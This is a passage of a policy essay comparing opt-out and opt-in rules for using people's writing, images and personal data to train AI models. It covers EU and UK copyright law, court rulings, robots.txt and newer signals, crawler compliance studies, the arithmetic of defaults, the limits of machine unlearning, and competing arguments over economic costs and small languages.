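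EU copyright law has had a text and data mining exception since 2019. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for automated analysis, including for profit, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved this use. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations, museums, libraries and archives may copy works for scientific research even if the rights holder objects.

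German courts have begun to decide how these rules apply. A photographer sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from an agency's website, whose terms banned automated copying. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, partly because software in 2021 couldn't reliably read a reservation written in ordinary language. The illustrator therefore can't be sure that a polite notice under her drawings is enough. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the exception doesn't cover song lyrics that a model has memorised, so an author who forgot to opt out may still have a claim if a model can reproduce her work.

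The United Kingdom allows this kind of copying only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 its government proposed an exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Creators objected strongly. Among respondents to the online consultation, 88% wanted developers to obtain licences in every case, and 3% supported the government's plan. By March 2026 the government had stopped calling the opt-out its preferred option but had not chosen a replacement.

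Under British law, a company needs the illustrator's permission to copy her drawings in Britain to train a commercial model, but it can train the model elsewhere. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court in London then held that the model itself was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs it was trained on, because it didn't store them.

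### How a website says no

The oldest opt-out signal is robots.txt, a text file from 1994 that lists the parts of a website that crawlers should stay out of. It has no general way to allow search engines but forbid AI training, so a site has to name each crawler it wants to block. Hutiri and colleagues compare it with newer proposals. With TDMRep, rights holders can state their terms for a whole site, a single page or a single file, and can put them in the file's metadata. One version of ai.txt distinguishes between actions, so a site could allow an AI system to translate a text but not to train on it.

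Whoever runs a website controls most of these signals. The illustrator can edit her own site's robots.txt file, but not that of a fan site that reposts her drawings. TDMRep metadata could stay with a reposted drawing, but not if the fan uploads a screenshot. The nurse cannot edit the forum's robots.txt file.

Opt-outs also depend on crawlers obeying them. Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University changed the robots.txt files on their university's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The stricter the instruction, the less often the bots complied, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. Other crawlers posed as bots with wider permission. No single compliance rate can describe this behavior, because a bot may obey a request to slow down but ignore a request to leave.

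Another study that Hutiri and colleagues cite found that CommonPool, a crawled dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images, contains hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices. This shows that ordinary notices do little to prevent scraping. Many of them are only words on a page or in a picture, so crawlers didn't necessarily disobey a machine-readable signal each time.

Opt-out signals can keep a lot of text out of training when companies obey them. Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains in 2024 and found that, within a year, new restrictions had closed off about 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. News organisations and other large publishers have staff who can set up these restrictions, but forum users and most illustrators don't, so the opt-out mainly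 serves those who already had lawyers. New restrictions also don't remove the copies that developers already have.

### How the default decides

Suppose a forum has a million members. If someone explained training to each of them, 600,000 would refuse and 400,000 would agree. But only 5% of members ever open the settings page, and those who do are typical of the rest.

Under an opt-out rule, 30,000 people refuse in time (5% of the 600,000 who object), and the developer trains on the posts of the other 970,000. Under an opt-in rule, 20,000 people agree (5% of the 400,000 who are willing), and the developer trains only on their posts. Although the members' opinions are the same in both cases, the developer uses posts from 97% of them under the opt-out rule and 2% under the opt-in rule.

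The gap doesn't depend on what people want. If r is the share who act and p is the share who would refuse, then:

opt-out includes 1 − rp  
opt-in includes r(1 − p)  
difference = 1 − r

If 5% of people act on their preference, switching from opt-in to opt-out raises the share of people whose data is used by 95 percentage points, whether everyone favours or opposes the use. Under either rule, people's opinions can change that share by at most 5 points.

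Both rules also go against some people's wishes. In the example, the opt-out rule includes the data of 570,000 people who would have refused, and the opt-in rule leaves out 380,000 who would have agreed. If these mistakes were equally bad, lawmakers should choose the default that most people would pick. But wrongly including someone is harder to correct, because their data is hard to remove from the present model, whereas someone wrongly left out can join the next one.

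Defaults can affect whether people consent. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked Americans whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they had to opt out, 82% stayed in. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed, so the opt-out came closer to what people wanted. For AI training, the evidence suggests that opt-in comes closer. The public respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey overwhelmingly wanted developers to get copyright holders' consent before training, which an opt-out doesn't require.

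A forced choice would solve the problem for a chatbot's own users, because the company could ask them once before they start, but it wouldn't work for scraped data, because the people concerned never visit the developer's website.

### Leaving a trained model

An objection works best before training, when the developer can still delete the text from its collection. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that the right to object becomes largely theoretical after training.

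Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. For the most reliable kind, a developer must plan before training. It divides its data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. When the nurse objects, the developer retrains only the model that saw her thread, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. The resulting system is free of her posts. But each model learns from less data, which usually makes the combined system worse, and a leading chatbot is normally one large model rather than a combination of models.

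The other kind adjusts a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. To test this, Pratyush Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors for TOFU, a 2024 benchmark, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and trained a model on them. They then tried to make the model forget some of the authors, and compared it with a model that had never been trained on those authors. None of their methods made the two models behave alike.

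A model can also seem to have forgotten material that it still retains. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models made to unlearn material while staying useful still kept 21% of it on average. Storing the models' parameters with less precision, a routine way to cut running costs, raised the figure to 83%. These tests used much smaller models than today's leading chatbots, so they don't show the limit of what a wealthy developer could do now.

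Unlearning is therefore most useful for a specific item that someone can name and test for, such as the false story about Holmen or a drawing that a model reproduces. It is hard to say what success would mean for the nurse's thread, because she never objected to the model repeating her posts, and if it can't repeat any of them, there is nothing to test. Leaving her posts out of the next model's training data is more dependable. Developers replace their models often, so the wait needn't be long.

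### Are individual rights over training data pointless?

Moerel argues that regulators are putting people "on the wrong footing" by telling them to use their rights over training data. Regulators already require developers to remove personal data as far as possible. Once a developer has done so, there is little left for a person to inspect or correct, and keeping records that let the developer find each person would undo the anonymisation. Deleting an item from the training data doesn't change a model that is already trained, and may not change the next one either.

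She thinks opt-out lists could make things worse, because many people won't register and the developer may then treat their silence as permission. It would be better to make developers responsible for removing the data of people who aren't public figures and for blocking answers about them. People could still complain about outputs, where a complaint can have an effect.

Much of this is persuasive. The numbers on defaults support her point about lists, and a duty on developers would protect the brother even if he didn't know what a crawler is. Blocking an answer also does more for the private man than deleting four news items.

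But the argument depends on developers doing what regulators ask, and the right to see and challenge training data is one of the few ways to discover that they haven't. Moerel also concedes that a model can't learn to follow ordinary sentences if developers remove all personal data, so some will always remain. She notes that developers can search for a particular picture much more easily than for a passage of text, so the illustrator's request at least isn't futile.

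Moerel judges a right by its effect on a model's outputs. That suits accuracy and confidentiality, but it doesn't answer people like Lapine and the nurse, who object to the training itself. It's better to conclude that individual rights still matter but shouldn't be the main protection.

### The case for permissive rules

The strongest public argument for an opt-out is the economic cost that an opt-in would impose on everyone else. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, estimates that unrestricted text and data mining would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's economy by 2035. It estimates that the existing opt-out would preserve €942 billion of that, compared with an opt-in regime that substantially slows AI development.

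The funding doesn't make the figures wrong, but they look doubtful for another reason. The opt-out yields €942 billion, which is €258 billion less than the full gain. If its advantage over an opt-in is also €942 billion, then an opt-in must produce no additional growth. This is hard to believe, since developers could still use licensed works, works whose copyright has expired, and material from people who agree. The estimate also covers copyright and not personal data, so it is little help in deciding whether to scrape the carers' forum.

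Biga's point about the difficulty of asking is better. If every item needs permission, so many people can refuse that a valuable collection may never be assembled, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. Sending requests to 100 million people at €2 each would cost €200 million, far less than Anthropic's settlement over pirated books. The main difficulty is finding the people, because nobody knows how to reach someone who posted under a username in 2015.

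**Small languages** would suffer most if an opt-in rule excluded everyone who didn't answer. Suppose English has 5 trillion tokens online, a small language has 2 billion, and the rule leaves 2% of each. That leaves 100 billion tokens of English, which is still enough to train a capable model, but only 40 million of the small language, or about 300 novels. Its speakers might then get chatbots that work badly in their language or know little about their country. Biga makes a similar argument about local archives. But Te Hiku Media's recordings of spoken Māori show that a community can build its own tools with permission, and a small community may be easier to ask than a large one.

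The needs of research are a weaker argument for letting companies train freely, because a law can treat research and commercial training separately. The EU's copyright exception for scientific research applies even when copyright holders object. India's act also exempts research and statistics on certain conditions, including that nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person.

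Biga also argues, much as Google does, that copyright still protects creators at the output stage, but that protection doesn't help someone who would have refused to take part in training.

Supporters of opt-in argue that opt-out makes the wrong party do the work. A developer knows what it is collecting, while a person whose data is used would have to discover the collection, find every copy and repeat the refusal for every new system. Hutiri and colleagues think this burden makes opting out unachievable in practice. Opt-in also fits copyright law better, because copyright normally requires permission before copying.

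Neither opt-in nor opt-out suits every kind of data. Asking first is reasonable for private messages, health records and recordings of one person's voice, where the possible harm is serious and the developer usually knows whom to ask or can do without the data. An opt-in rule for ordinary public writing would exclude the work of millions of people who don't mind its use, mostly because they wouldn't respond. An opt-out rule for such writing is defensible if one request reaches every developer, covers copies on other websites and takes effect no later than the next model, but no current system meets those conditions.

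### Which interests the regimes protect

None of these regimes protects an artist's style, and they protect accuracy only incidentally. The table shows where each one helps and whom it leaves out.

| Regime | What it asks of the developer | Interests it mainly protects | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: legitimate interests and right to object | Pass the three-part test and consider objections | Confidentiality, some accuracy, a limited say in use | People who never learn of the training |
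| GDPR: special categories | Avoid the data or meet a specific exception | Confidentiality and dignity | Ordinary facts, such as the choir and the bus route |
| Irish commitments of December 2026 | Don't train on private messages | Confidentiality, including that of third parties | Public posts |
| Article 88bis (not yet law) | Pass the same test, with AI named as a possible legitimate interest | The same as the GDPR now, possibly with less weight in the balance | Anyone who wants to refuse without giving reasons |
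| India's act (main duties from 2027) | Get consent unless the purpose is on the list | A say in use for people whom others write about | People who published their own data |
| EU text and data mining exception | Obey machine-readable reservations | Authorship, and some bargaining power over payment | People who own no copyright, and research uses |
| UK copyright law | Get a licence for commercial copying in the UK | Authorship and payment | Works that companies copy abroad |
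| robots.txt, TDMRep and ai.txt | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires obedience | A say in use for whoever controls the site or file | People who post on other people's sites |
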